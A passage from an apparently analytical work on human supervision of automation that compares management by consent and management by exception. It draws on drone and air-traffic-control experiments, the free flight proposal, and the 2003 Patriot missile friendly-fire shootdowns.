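Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) obtained a more mixed result in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. In their simulation, one operator supervised four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. They compared four levels of decision support, the highest being management by exception, and varied how often the operator had to revise the plan.

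Management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target by mistake. The scoring system awarded points for completing the mission and deducted points for actions that worked against it, so any ranking by total score depends on the penalty for destroying a friendly target. A commander who cares much more about friendly targets than about delays could reasonably reject management by exception despite its advantages on other measures. The other three levels offered less automation in different ways, so the result does not show how the same software would have performed if it had waited for approval.

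Operators performed worst at the level of automation just below management by exception. Its software showed a timeline of the periods in which the operator would probably have too much to do, and suggested ways to relieve them. Mitchell and colleagues had expected the timeline to help, but operators used it to try to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once when they should have dealt with the next few minutes, and this extra planning overwhelmed them.

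Management by exception did not remove the waits either. Across the experiment, most of the waiting time arose because operators had lost track of what was going on, not because they were busy with another drone. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) reports a similar problem in a model of how many drones one person can control. Accounting for all kinds of waiting lowered the predicted number by up to 67 per cent. Under highly automated management by exception, lost situation awareness alone still reduced it by 36 per cent.

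An invented example shows a loss of about that size. Suppose each drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 6 seconds of attention. While one drone flies alone, the operator can attend to 10 others, so he can supervise 11 in all. Now suppose he also needs 4 seconds each time to work out what the drone has been doing. Each drone then takes 10 seconds, and he can attend to only 6 others during the 60 seconds. His total falls from 11 drones to 7, or by 36 per cent, and a faster approval button would not shorten the 4 seconds that caused the drop.

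Reynolds compared consent and exception more directly. His participants were 24 students with an average age of 22. Eight were training as pilots, eight as air traffic controllers, and eight were studying human factors (how people work with machines). He paid each student $15 and offered $100 to the best performer.

A simulated drone flew a fixed route and took pictures at 15 places. Software marked the vehicles it classified as threats with red boxes, and it was right 80 per cent of the time. The participant had to check the boxes and correct any mistakes. Under consent, nothing happened to a picture until the participant accepted or rejected it. Under exception, the software processed the picture by itself after 15 seconds unless the participant dealt with it first. A participant who needed longer could press a "hold" button to restart the 15 seconds.

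Participants also had other tasks. Twice in each trial, an intruding aircraft appeared on the map at a random moment, and the participant had to click on it and type a code. From time to time, a status light turned yellow or red, and the participant had to respond in a similar way.

Reynolds predicted that management by consent would make participants more accurate and more aware of the situation, and that management by exception would make them faster and reduce their workload. He also expected the student pilots to be the most accurate and the student controllers the fastest. He found no significant differences among the groups in performance, workload or situation awareness.

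The design may explain why. If the software got a fifth of the pictures wrong, each run contained only about three errors, so one lucky or unlucky click would change a participant's score a lot. With eight people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable. The 15-second window may also have been too long. If the participants answered almost every time, or pressed "hold" when they could not, they were doing practically the same job in both conditions.

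The number of drones may also matter, because an operator with more of them will leave more proposals unanswered. Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, therefore varied the number of drones per operator under both consent and exception. They expected the best number to depend on which of the two was used. They also suggested that future systems may need *adaptive automation*, which changes its own level as the situation changes. An operator might then approve each action when he has two drones, but have to object to the actions he does not want when he has eight.

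Such a switch also carries a risk, because an operator who does not notice it may stay silent, thinking the drone is waiting for his consent. A rule that silence counts as consent only for harmless actions, whatever the number of drones, would be easier to remember.

The experiments do not settle which arrangement is better. Ruff and colleagues found advantages for consent, Mitchell and colleagues found both advantages and serious errors under exception, and Reynolds found no significant difference. The experiments differed in their tasks, displays and time available, and any of these differences may explain the disagreement.

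### Can laboratory experiments guide designers?

Some researchers think such disagreement is a reason to give up the whole approach. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the level of automation poorly predicts how people perform in complex workplaces. They were replying to David Kaber, who had developed a ten-level scale with Mica Endsley.

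Jamieson and Skraaning started from a 2014 review in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on levels of automation. Only four of these used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately and added their own then-unpublished experiment with nuclear power plant operators. For each experiment, the figures below give the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance on the main task in routine conditions. A value of 1 means performance rose with each step of automation, −1 means it fell with each step, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

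| Participants | Setting | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their expertise | Commercial simulator, complex scenarios | −0.816 |
| Active-duty military personnel | Laboratory simulator, futuristic scenarios | 0 |
| En route air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity simulator, several tasks | 0 |
| Airline pilots | Full-scope simulator, complex scenarios | 1 |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators | Full-scope simulator, complex scenarios | 0 |

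A designer could not predict much from these figures. The nuclear operators' situation awareness rose with automation (a correlation of 1), although the out-of-the-loop problem would be expected to lower it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the level of automation may predict performance on simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they object to applying those predictions to power stations and cockpits.

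The figures are weaker evidence than they look. The method ranks two levels as different only if the difference is statistically significant, so a small experiment can easily produce a 0 even when automation has a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the method. Five experiments with different tasks are also too few to rule out a pattern, though they show that nobody has yet established one for professionals doing complex work.

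According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber agrees with much of this criticism. He accepts that individual experiments have produced conflicting results and that researchers should move from artificial tasks to real workplace problems. But he argues that levels of automation are a handy tool and the best that researchers can currently offer designers, who should not have to discard them before there is a replacement. He would rather make the models more detailed so that they predict performance better.

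Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of an alternative does not make a bad tool good. They doubt that more detail would help, since researchers would then need even more data on human performance. They quote a 1985 paper by Price, who wrote that such data did not exist and probably never would. They suspect that the concept itself is flawed and that researchers should instead build up knowledge from prototypes and realistic experiments.

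Both sides also appeal to engineering practice. Kaber points out that SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineering, has adopted levels of automation for driving. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that these levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both act on the car's motion. They also cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to which several airlines first trained their pilots to use strictly defined levels but abandoned the definitions after some experience with them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer separately, and the resulting combinations do not fall into a single order from less to more automation.

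Engineers who automate oil drilling had a similar experience. At a 2014 workshop, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield services company Schlumberger said that a technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation. When he asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, nobody said yes.

Kaber's argument is stronger for the choice between consent and exception than for the scale as a whole. A designer must decide what the system will do when nobody answers, and the two middle levels describe that decision precisely. This does not necessarily mean that they also predict how many errors people will catch. Olson and Sarter's pilots were professionals, and they made mistakes largely because of what the display showed them and what they expected the computer to do. Two systems at the same level can differ in both respects.

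Real workplaces also raise questions that the scale does not cover. Jamieson and Skraaning, working on designs for highly automated nuclear plants, had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that represents them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member or the whole crew should interact with the automation. In a shared control room, each operator may stay silent, assuming that a colleague is checking the system's proposal. Under management by exception, the system would then go ahead even though nobody had checked the proposal.

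## Air traffic controllers as managers of exceptions

In the 1990s, the US aviation industry proposed making management by exception the normal way of controlling air traffic. Most airliners then flew along fixed airways, and a controller had to approve each change of course or altitude. Under the proposal, known as *free flight*, aircraft would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, and controllers would step in only when this failed.

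### The free flight proposal

According to MIT Technology Review's *Delayed Takeoff*, the idea dates from the 1965 master's thesis of an engineer named Cotton, later a manager at United Airlines. He suggested that aircraft could keep their distance from one another by exchanging data automatically and displaying it in the cockpit. The necessary equipment did not exist then, but by the 1990s satellite navigation could fix an aircraft's position more precisely than radar, and digital links could broadcast that position to nearby aircraft.

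In 1995, a task force of RTCA, a non-profit body through which the US government and industry consult on aviation, drew up a plan to give aircraft operators "the freedom to select their path and speed in real-time" (quoted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control*, 1998). Controllers would restrict that freedom only to keep aircraft apart, avoid overloading airports, protect reserved airspace and ensure safety.

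Airlines hoped to save fuel and time by flying more directly and making better use of the wind. In one simulation cited by the council, this saved 6 per cent of the fuel used on a set of cross-country routes. Some of the gains could disappear near the airports, where aircraft that had arrived early would have to queue. When the US authorities let more flights file their preferred routes, several aircraft chose the same one and slowed each other down, which a pilot could hardly have foreseen from a single cockpit. Some had to return to the old route.

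The term "free flight" was used for several different divisions of authority. In the loosest version, the controller only watched until aircraft got into danger, and then overrode the pilots. In a stricter version, pilots announced each manoeuvre and flew it unless the controller vetoed it, which is management by exception in the exact sense. The most cautious version kept management by consent, but pilots made many more requests than before and controllers granted most of them.

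The council also reports a simulation in which Endsley and colleagues compared several ways of dividing authority between pilots and controllers. When pilots had the most authority, aircraft more often came closer together than the rules allow. Controllers' situation awareness also declined as pilots' authority grew. The council suggests that people remember a change less well if they only watched it happen. Traffic that leaves the fixed routes also loses the regular pattern that helps controllers keep track of it.

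### An aircraft without a radio

Dekker and Woods wanted to know how a controller in this role would decide when to step in. Nobody had built the system yet, so they wrote "future incidents" for it, using events such as thunderstorms and radio failures that can happen under any form of air traffic control. They developed the incidents with controllers, pilots and other specialists who did not take part in the sessions.

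For the session they describe in detail, the researchers brought together four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, a flight dispatcher (who plans and follows flights for an airline) and a pilot with 32 years' experience. The participants first studied mock pages from future controllers' handbooks and official circulars, based on the RTCA plan. They then gathered around a still picture of a future radar screen, and the researchers briefed them as if they were taking over from a colleague at the end of a shift. They marked their proposals on the picture and argued about them while a camera recorded the session.

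The picture showed two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed. Its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, was sending the code for a radio failure. The aircraft's last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that it could already be at 37,000. The group also could not agree on where it was going. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, and another thought it would fly to its destination and circle there until its planned arrival time. The flight plan led to the airline's home base, but the pilot in the group doubted that most crews would continue that far.

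One controller suggested asking the airline's dispatch office, which might receive engine data showing whether the aircraft was climbing. Others objected to the amount of coordination this would take. Dekker and Woods warn more generally that when a system spreads knowledge among many participants, they may together have everything needed to solve a problem, but nobody may put it together in time.

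To deal with the other aircraft, one member of the group first proposed taking control of all the incoming traffic at once and keeping the aircraft five miles apart. The others objected that a controller would suddenly be responsible for a whole rush-hour wave, which one of them called "a mad scramble". Another thought five miles might be twice the distance needed.

The next idea was to leave the pilots in charge but have them announce every manoeuvre before they flew it. A controller replied that he could not attend to all those messages while handling an emergency. Someone then suggested controlling only the aircraft at the front of the wave, which were in the most danger. But the aircraft behind them would still be choosing their own paths, and the controllers feared they might steer the two groups into each other.

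The only remaining option was to warn the incoming crews, but the controllers could tell them little because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. One controller finally asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another said that the incoming crews would see the aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays. That was doubtful, because those displays get altitude from the other aircraft's transponder, and the silent aircraft's transponder had stopped sending it.

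### When, how broadly and how deeply to intervene

The radio failure was an anomaly, but whether it was also an exception, in Dekker and Woods's sense, depended on how well the other crews would cope with it. The group noticed the anomaly easily and spent their effort trying to predict what a dozen or more people would do next, which none of their instruments measured.

Even with a clear exception, controllers would have faced three linked choices: when to intervene, how many aircraft to take over and how much freedom to take from each. Early on, a controller cannot tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so an early intervention has to cover many of them. That holds up traffic, overloads the controller and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. A controller who waits learns which aircraft are in danger, but the situation may have worsened so far that he has to direct each of them in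 detail. He then has time for only a few, which leaves controlled and uncontrolled aircraft mixed in the same airspace.

Dekker and Woods call this a *double bind*, because the manager of exceptions has equally good but different reasons not to act early and not to act late. They report the same links between the three choices in their other sessions, on turbulence, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure. They argue that training might ease the problem slightly but cannot remove it.

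The bind depends on how early the number of aircraft that might be involved falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose a controller needs 20 seconds to instruct each aircraft. Ten minutes before a possible collision, 40 aircraft might be involved, and instructing them all would take more than 13 minutes. Two minutes before, only 4 might still be involved. Instructing them would take 80 seconds, leaving the last crew 40 seconds to move out of the way. If the number had already fallen to 10 with five minutes left, instructing them would take 200 seconds, leaving the last crew 100 seconds.

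So there may be a good moment to intervene between too early and too late, if the uncertainty shrinks quickly enough. In the lost-radio incident it hardly shrank, because nobody could find out the aircraft's altitude or plans. Dekker and Woods's claim that the dilemma is permanent seems too strong for problems that become clear sooner, although those are also the problems that least need an experienced supervisor.

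### Why an alarm does not settle the matter

The obvious remedy is to have a computer alert the controller when to step in. The free flight planners wanted to base these alerts on measures such as the predicted distance between two aircraft or the density of the traffic. Dekker and Woods reply that somebody still has to choose the value that triggers the alarm. A cautious threshold produces warnings about conflicts that the crews would have resolved anyway, while a tolerant one alerts the controller only when the situation is already deteriorating. Someone still has to choose between intervening early and intervening late, but now an engineer does so in advance, without knowing the circumstances.

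Such an alarm also divides the work too sharply, because the automation does everything until the alarm sounds and the controller does everything afterwards. A controller who sees what is wrong with the computer's plan can influence it only by taking over completely.

Frequent false alarms may do less harm than this argument implies. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) cites a study by Wickens and colleagues in which controllers kept using a conflict-detection aid largely as before, although 45 per cent of its alerts were false. They checked the alerts against the raw data, and safety did not suffer. This favours an early setting, but only if controllers follow the traffic closely enough to check the alerts, which free flight would have made harder.

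Controllers also cannot easily learn from experience when to intervene. Intervening late tends to end in a close call, after which they start to step in sooner. Intervening early keeps them from seeing whether a conflict would have occurred, so after months without incident they cannot tell whether they have been preventing collisions or merely delaying flights. They may therefore start waiting longer again, until the next close call, and Dekker and Woods expect this cycle to repeat.

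Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a research program that repeatedly projects the paths of all aircraft forward. It flags pairs that would come too close under the current plans, or if the controller lost radio contact with every aircraft in the sector. A controller could use such a projection to see what an early instruction had prevented. But the program assumes that aircraft without contact keep following their routes, and the experts looking at the radar picture could not agree on that assumption.

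Dekker and Woods would replace the single alarm with a continuous display of how hard the automation is working. It might show that the software needs larger and more frequent corrections to keep two streams of traffic apart. The controller could then investigate the cause and take over part of the task before the software reached its limit. The display should also show what could happen next and present the traffic so that unusual patterns are quick to spot.

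Dekker and Woods also wanted controllers to have milder ways to intervene. In one session, the participants found it easier to tell all aircraft which area to avoid than to give each one a route. Such an instruction applies to every aircraft but takes little freedom from any of them, so it weakens the link between how broad an intervention is and how much work it takes. Dekker and Woods did not test the proposed display, and a steady stream of comments could distract a busy controller.

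### How much one session can show

The study is small, and its detailed account rests on six people and one incident. They worked as a group, whereas a controller on duty may have to decide alone. They had also spent their careers under the existing system, and controllers trained for free flight might have found the rules less awkward. An aircraft with no radio and no known altitude is a serious problem under any rules, and without a comparison group working under the rules then in force, the session cannot show how much of the difficulty came from free flight.

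Dekker and Woods deliberately left out time pressure so that the participants would consider as many possibilities as they could. A group that finds no good option with unlimited time is unlikely to find one in two minutes. But people under pressure often settle for a tolerable plan, and these participants were looking at a still picture, so they could keep raising objections without the situation changing.

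The session is therefore better evidence of what makes the decision hard than of how often controllers would get it wrong. The simulation by Endsley and colleagues is more informative about how often they would err, and its results give reason for concern.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The free flight studies examined whether a controller would intervene in time, but a veto also depends on how well the controller judges when to use it. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) examined that judgement with 16 professional controllers, and Westin's later thesis describes the experiment in detail.

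The controllers, all from the Shannon centre in Ireland, first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulated scenes. In each scene, the researchers put one pair of aircraft on a collision course, hidden among other traffic. The same traffic appeared four times, but the researchers rotated the picture and renamed the entry and exit points to disguise it.

Two weeks later, the controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Its advice actually replayed human solutions to the same conflicts. Half were the controller's own, and half were a colleague's different but workable solutions. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and could resolve the conflict another way after rejecting it.

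| Source of the advice | Accepted | Rejected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 25.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's different solution | 56.6% | 43.4% | 5.9 seconds |

The controllers preferred advice that matched their way of working, but they rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. They told the researchers afterwards that they had not recognised the solutions as theirs.

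A prejudice against machines might explain this. In a follow-up, five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to automation. In questionnaires, the controllers expressed a slight preference for the human adviser, but they did not accept more of the advice attributed to a colleague. With only five participants, the study could have missed a modest prejudice.

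Inconsistency is a more likely cause. When Westin analysed the solutions that controllers had worked out by hand, he found that each controller tended to stick to a general approach, such as passing one aircraft behind the other, but was less consistent about which way to turn an aircraft and by how much. A replay could therefore include a detail that the controller had chosen once but did not especially favour. Controllers also disagreed with one another, so a computer that suited one would not necessarily suit another.

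These rejections are poor evidence of how well the controllers can catch dangerous advice. The researchers had told them that all the advice would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. The experiment measured how often people refuse workable proposals. In the earlier example of a final veto, blocking 25 per cent of the good actions instead of 5 per cent would raise the break-even ratio of harms from 8.25 to about 41.

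In the simulator, a rejection had minor consequences because the controller could immediately give another instruction. The consequences would be much more serious if someone with a veto could stop a plan but had no time to replace it. A high rejection rate also does not prove careful supervision, since some rejections may reflect only a passing preference for a left turn.

The controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in dense traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic. Westin suggests that they may not have evaluated the advice fully under time pressure. Accepting an adequate solution sooner is sensible when there is more to do, but controllers could also accept a bad one when traffic is densest.

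The researchers also compared management by consent with management by exception, but Westin found no difference between the two and combined the results. Controllers usually replied within five or six seconds, so the rule for what happened if they did not reply seldom applied.

### What became of free flight

The most radical part of the proposal, letting crews keep their aircraft apart without a controller, did not become normal practice in busy airspace. The National Research Council's panel advised against giving pilots such broad authority. It wanted responsibility for separation to remain clearly on the ground, because shifting authority between cockpits and control rooms can cause confusion about who holds it at a given moment. The panel added that controllers would still be answerable for safety under free flight and should have authority to match. In the same year, the GAO, the audit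 office of the US Congress, also described free flight as a system in which controllers would keep the final say.

Some of the changes that US officials introduced under the name "free flight" even increased central control. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics the fallacies of free flight* (2000) describes planning meetings every two hours throughout the day and a "playbook" of prepared alternative routes. However, proposals for self-separation, in which aircraft keep their own distance from other traffic, did not disappear. *For Spacious Skies* sets out a way for such aircraft to share airspace with conventionally controlled traffic.

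European *free route airspace* gives pilots and airlines more choice before a flight but leaves the controller's authority during it much as it was. SKYbrary's *Free Route Airspace (FRA)* (2025) defines it as airspace where airlines may plan any available path between fixed entry and exit points, while air traffic control remains in charge of the flight. France completed the change to free route airspace above 30,500 feet in March 2026, according to CANSO's *Free Route Airspace across FABEC* (2026). Dubois, in *French Air Traffic Control Body Sees Full Free Route Airspace In 2028*, reports plans to extend it down to 19,500 feet across the country.

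In 2024, EUROCONTROL's upper-airspace centre at Maastricht introduced a display called LORD to help controllers resolve conflicts. *Solution space path planning* (2026) explains that displays of this type show the limits within which an aircraft can safely manoeuvre, rather than recommending a manoeuvre. The controller makes the plan and can follow personal preferences, such as for left turns, so there is no machine proposal to veto. However, people working this way often miss the most efficient solution, so the paper presents an algorithm that builds on such displays to find routes.

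Maastricht's plans go further. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would propose the best solutions and, under certain conditions, such as night traffic, carry them out itself. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, sums up the aim as leaving routine work to the machine so that controllers can concentrate on difficult work. Free flight had much the same aim, except that pilots would have taken over the routine work.

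The National Research Council's panel thought that automation should only suggest an action when a decision is both uncertain and risky, but accepted more automation where the risk is low. The risk may well be low when a few airliners cross an almost empty sky at night. A quiet sector that begins to fill, or in which an aircraft loses its radio, is a harder case, because a controller who has left the traffic to the computer would then have to take over again. EUROCONTROL slides on an early version of ARGOS list a separate study to establish which traffic is "basic".

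## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles, which defend troops and bases against missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. A Patriot crew may have one minute or less to find out what is going on, while an air traffic controller who has to take back a quiet sector may have several. The official accounts of the Tornado shootdown describe a Patriot crew that chose to fire. People often describe the shootdowns as the work of a machine that fired by itself, which is close to the truth for the F/A-18.

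### What a Patriot crew can stop

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. Software tracks each object the radar detects and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on a radar's signal. The classification depends on the object's flight path and on whether it responds to an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew should then use information the radar cannot supply, such as where friendly aircraft are due to fly, to judge whether the object is a valid target.

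A switch sets the Patriot battery to semi-automatic or automatic mode, as John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, which is management by consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is management by exception. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight if he recognises the mistake before the missile reaches its target.

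Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is all or nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence an engagement. The engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s US system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where it is far easier to confuse a target with something else.

When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the Scuds left too little time for people to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. Hawley writes that the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

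### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, four times the 15 seconds that the Human–Automation Collaboration Taxonomy gives for a Patriot operator's veto. They launched a missile, which killed both airmen instantly.

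The summary does not give the battery's mode. Its statement that the crew launched the missile fits semi-automatic mode better, but does not prove it. US Central Command, which oversaw the war, also treated the launch as the crew's act. Its investigators found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode but does not give this battery's setting.

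The word "autonomous" may have helped spread the story that the machine acted alone. The British inquiry used it to describe a battery working without a direct link to its battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries. FlightGlobal reported that the system was "operating in autonomous mode", which readers could easily take to mean it fired automatically.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore saw less of the surrounding air traffic, and the inquiry thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

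The aircraft's IFF equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry counted the missing code as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure in the Tornado would presumably have stopped it from replying in either code.

If the crew had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might therefore have saved the aircraft in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the battery would have fired unless the crew intervened.

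### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, this added a consent step to a system that worked by exception.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre. The centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front reported a missile too, and its crew concluded that they were the target. These matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", according to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

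The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

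The Washington Post gives a different version, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary in more detail, though it is a rewritten news report and so a weaker source. According to the quoted summary, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles were then launched, and the staff had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This fits Hawley's account. The Post may have condensed the order "to launch status" into an order to launch.

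If Hawley is right, a person set off the launch without deciding to fire. The automation did more than the tactical director had asked, just as the airline pilot's automation removed his altitude restrictions when he entered a new runway into it.

The accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor carried its own seeker, which searched for the missile near the predicted position and found the F/A-18 instead. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, offers a possible link between the two accounts. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The F/A-18 could therefore have caused the false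 track without the software classifying the aircraft as a missile.

Interference would also make the agreement between the batteries much weaker evidence than it seemed. If each battery had a 1 per cent chance of showing a false missile and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong together only once in 10,000 times. But if the radars disturbed each other, a false track on one screen might make one on the other quite likely.

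None of these accounts gives the time the tactical director had before the launch. He had almost no time after it. According to the NBC copy, White's father said that the missiles reached the aircraft less than 10 seconds after his son saw them launch. An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement while the missiles were in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and the short flight time supports his view. Central Command later told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

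### What went wrong besides the lack of time

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three broad shortfalls: poor IFF, too little shared knowledge of the air situation, and a way of operating the Patriot that did not suit the war. The causes fall into four groups, which are failures of time, information, skill and expectation, though several fit more than one group.

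The crews were not to blame for much of the information they lacked. The board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence systems often could not exchange data or determine whether two radars were tracking the same object. In the Tornado's case, the planners of the return route had not taken the Patriot positions into account, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

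The British inquiry also found that training had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The software's criteria for identifying missiles were based on anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Almost all of the air traffic was friendly. During 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriots wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties. But those two were among only 11 targets that the Patriots fired at. A crew could therefore be wrong to trust a missile report even though the system rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile.

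The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18 per cent rate unacceptable. Ding puts the rate at 25 per cent (3 of 12) because he also counts an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The battery did not fire, but the pilot did, damaging the radar and injuring no one.

Lack of skill made it harder for crews to question what they saw. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army assigned less experienced crews and shortened their training, which consisted largely of routine drills. The British inquiry considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but found that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

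The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that even good training would make people reliable at it. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Hawley had a stake in this conclusion because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But he gave that warning 11 years before the shootdowns, without the benefit of hindsight. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that his laboratory's team found "no surprises" and thought the crews had done what their training and commanders had encouraged.

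Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule a classification. He places more blame on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the system, with little feedback from users until it was almost finished. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or covered it in training.

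This explains well why the Tornado appeared on the screen as a missile. It does not show that the crew was powerless, since waiting slightly longer would probably have produced a new classification. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director mainly needed to know what his own order would do. He might have learned this from better training or a clearer display.

Similar accidents have since happened with other weapons. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness". Janes reported that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es during Iranian attacks in March 2026, and that Central Command had not yet given a cause.

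### Is a weak veto better than no defence?

Defenders of automatic mode reply that a ballistic missile can hit before an operator has time to approve the response. When consent takes too long, they argue, the choice is between a weak veto and no defence. Hawley accepts much of this argument. He says that operators could not keep up with a large missile attack if they had to take part in each engagement, and that operators who trust the automation too little can also cause a failure.

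The aftermath of the second shootdown supports the argument. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved the shot, which was a strict form of consent. Hawley writes that there was often too little time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took the Patriots out of the war, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

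A missed missile can kill many people, as in 1991, when a Scud that a Patriot had failed to intercept killed 28 soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Of the nine missile engagements in 2003, the Defense Science Board judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful, and no attacking missile caused damage or casualties.

The break-even calculation for the rerouting system also gives a rough comparison here. Of the 11 engagements in 2003, 9 were right and 2 were wrong. If crews failed to respond equally often in right and wrong engagements, management by exception would do less harm than management by consent as long as a wrongful shot was less than 4.5 times (9/2) as bad as failing to fire at a missile. A missile that hits a crowded barracks can kill far more people than a wrongful shot at a fighter aircraft, so the calculation favours management by exception. The balance would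 change if most of the incoming missiles were likely to land in empty desert, or if airliners were flying nearby.

However, the calculation does not account for differences in urgency between the engagements. Since automatic mode is easiest to justify against ballistic missiles, a sensible compromise might be to use it only for them and require consent for everything else. This would have given some protection to aircraft in the Tornado's position, but none to the F/A-18, because the system had classified the false track as a ballistic missile. When the software's classification of a target determines whether the crew must consent, a mistaken classification can remove the crew's chance to correct it.

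The armed forces also had options besides a weak veto and no defence, and these would have taken no time during an attack. They could have repaired the IFF system, loaded the missing codes, narrowed the classification criteria and given returning aircraft safe corridors. Each measure would have reduced the number of false targets that crews had to judge. The Defense Science Board recommended several such changes along with more operator control. Without them, more control might only have given crews more responsibility for decisions they could not make well.

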